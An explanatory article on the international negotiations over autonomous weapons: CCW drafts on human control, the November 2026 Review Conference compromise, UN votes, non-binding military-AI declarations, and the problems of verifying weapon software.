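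A post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, concludes that the report does little more than restate existing law. Türkiye intends to read it that way. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control". Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" but a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

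### What the control clause would require of the munition

The drafts listed four main ways for a state to exercise judgement and control. According to in den Bosch, the adopted text also specifies how to do so. The table applies these four measures to the loitering munition, using the wording of the December 2025 draft.

| Measure in the draft | The loitering munition |
|---|---|
| A "responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations | Passes if the officer properly assesses the search area before launch |
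| Effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Has all four limits, but they may be too loose |
| No significant change to "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | Passes, because the software does not change in flight |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Passes without a radio link if it disarms itself after 40 minutes |

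The munition could therefore satisfy most of the clause without anyone looking at the vehicle it strikes. Whether it satisfies the second measure depends on the officer's knowledge of the area. The draft sets no maximum area or duration, so two armies could approve very different searches under the same wording. It also says only that states "should" take these measures.

The third measure would prohibit a munition that found no radar from searching another seven square kilometres. It applies less clearly to a fleet of reusable drones that retrains its own target-recognition software after every strike. The search area, the time and the official target type would stay the same, so an army could say that the mission parameters had not changed. But the software might now classify crane lorries as radar vehicles. A treaty could close this loophole by requiring human approval before a weapon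 changes its target-recognition software or its mission.

Earlier drafts also limited the kinds of object an autonomous weapon may attack. The ICRC complained that the July draft had dropped this limit, and asked for a clause restricting such weapons to military objectives by nature. The munition already meets that restriction. Without the clause, an army could use a similar weapon against civilian lorries that it suspects of carrying ammunition, whose status as targets can change within hours.

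### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Britain did not join the 2025 declaration, although it calls the CCW its preferred forum, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

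Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have blocked it.

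Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own "forms and methods" of human control. The United States also argues that existing law is enough. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which committed it to very little.

Procedure took up much of the week. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties had met to formally review the convention but never did so. Procedural trouble also affected the CCW's 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

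The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

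That is still a step beyond the 2023 mandate, under which the group produced only *elements* of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Campaigners called it watered-down, with some justification, because Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disagreements. The obstacle was that a few powerful states did not want to be bound, and two more years of drafting will not change that unless their interests change.

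### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted there for a resolution that set up two days of informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. In a further resolution on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, while recognising that new technology could sometimes help to protect civilians.

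In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. Anews reports that the ICRC counts 163 states in favour and describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. About as many states had supported the 2024 resolution, which asked only for two days of talks.

The gap between 163 states in New York and about 100 in Geneva is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is about 84 percent of the UN's 193 members and the second is about 78 percent of the CCW's 128 parties. A vote in the committee also commits a government to little, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige any state to accept the treaty that might follow.

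### Non-binding agreements on military AI

The CCW talks cover weapons that attack without human intervention. An operations room where an officer approves a target every 90 seconds falls outside their scope because the officer's click counts as an intervention. Governments use "human-centric" language most freely in a separate set of non-binding agreements on military AI in general.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Around 60 states, including the United States and China, supported the first summit's call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. China declined to endorse the "human-centric" blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration,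 and the United States and China did not.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states joined, many of them American allies, but China and Russia did not. States that endorse it promise to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to test it, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a person to approve an attack, so it is close to the Pentagon's policy.

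In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The UN held its first informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum, but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

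Supporters of non-binding agreements often argue that major powers will accept them more readily than a treaty. The 2023 REAIM summit gave this argument some support, but the 2026 summit gave it much less. By then, both leading AI powers had declined to endorse a non-binding text. Such agreements can still be useful for decision-support software, which no treaty proposal in the CCW would regulate. The ICRC has made 16 preliminary recommendations on this software, including training on automation bias and a real ability to challenge what the system recommends.

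### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty point out that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, which nobody in the talks disputes. A weapon that cannot distinguish a radar vehicle from a bus is already unlawful to use in a town. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a ban could lead to civilian deaths.

Lawyers still disagree about how early an officer can make the judgements that existing law requires. If states leave this question to national policy, each will decide for itself, and Austria has warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty could set one answer for all its members.

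A treaty would also be harder to abandon than a policy. An American president can order a new weapons directive by memorandum, whereas leaving a treaty requires public notice and usually a waiting period. But a state that feels threatened enough will still leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the 1997 landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

The same fear produces the strongest objection to limits on autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams every radio link, an army that has given up such weapons may lose ground and people to an army that has kept them. Ukraine needs autonomous weapons more urgently than almost any other country. Yet it was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB, which cites The Guardian. This suggests that Ukraine does not expect a protocol to forbid the drones it relies on,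 though a stricter text might test that expectation.

States have options between a full treaty and no action. A SIPRI researcher argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers are weighing a range of them. For example, states could adopt a short binding ban on weapons that target people and leave limits on area and duration to shared guidance, which they could tighten as test results came in.

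### Can anyone verify software?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will choose its own targets, because a piloted drone and a loitering munition can use the same airframe, camera and chip. A state could show inspectors the piloted version and install the target-search software the night before an attack. Engineers on the X-62A test aircraft updated its AI agents within hours.

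States are also unlikely to let rivals inspect their software. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Access would be of limited help anyway, because inspectors would have to test the software as well as read it, and the state could replace the tested version the next day.

This rules out the kind of verification that some nuclear treaties have, but most of the law of war has never had it. Nobody inspects an air force in advance to check that it will spare hospitals. Investigators examine attacks afterwards, and the prospect of exposure deters some violations. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same way if it required states to record who approved each launch, for what area and for how long, and to keep a copy of the software version used.

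A ban on a capability would be easier to enforce than a limit on use, because investigators can learn more from a recovered drone about what its software could do than about how a crew used it. Enforcement would still be complicated if the munition's recogniser can detect people. That ability makes the weapon safer when it is used to hold fire, for example if a family is nearby, but it is also the main component of a weapon that targets people. Investigators would have to find out whether detecting a person stops the attack or starts it, which they could do by running test images through the whole system rather than through the recogniser alone.

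### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty could write one without the states that oppose it. This happened with landmines. After negotiations under the CCW's consensus rule produced only weak limits, a group of states adopted the 1997 ban in a separate process. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to start, because a majority there can launch negotiations.

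Russia says that discussing the weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive, and Britain calls the convention "uniquely suited" to the work because of its legal, military and technical expertise. The more serious problem is that a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind three states with some of the strongest reasons to build these weapons, and might mostly restrain armies that were already cautious.

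A treaty could still have some effect on states that do not join. Allies that had joined might refuse to host or help operate the banned weapons, and suppliers in member states might have to stop selling components for them. A ban on weapons that target people would suit such a treaty best, because it has a clear boundary and armies would give up less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons. Rules on area and duration would achieve less under a treaty that leaves out the main users, since their purpose is to change how those users plan attacks.

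Going outside the CCW now would also give opponents a reason to stop cooperating with the expert group before it reports. Waiting until 2028 avoids that, but armies will keep buying and using the weapons. Any of the 128 parties can also still reject whatever legal form the group recommends.
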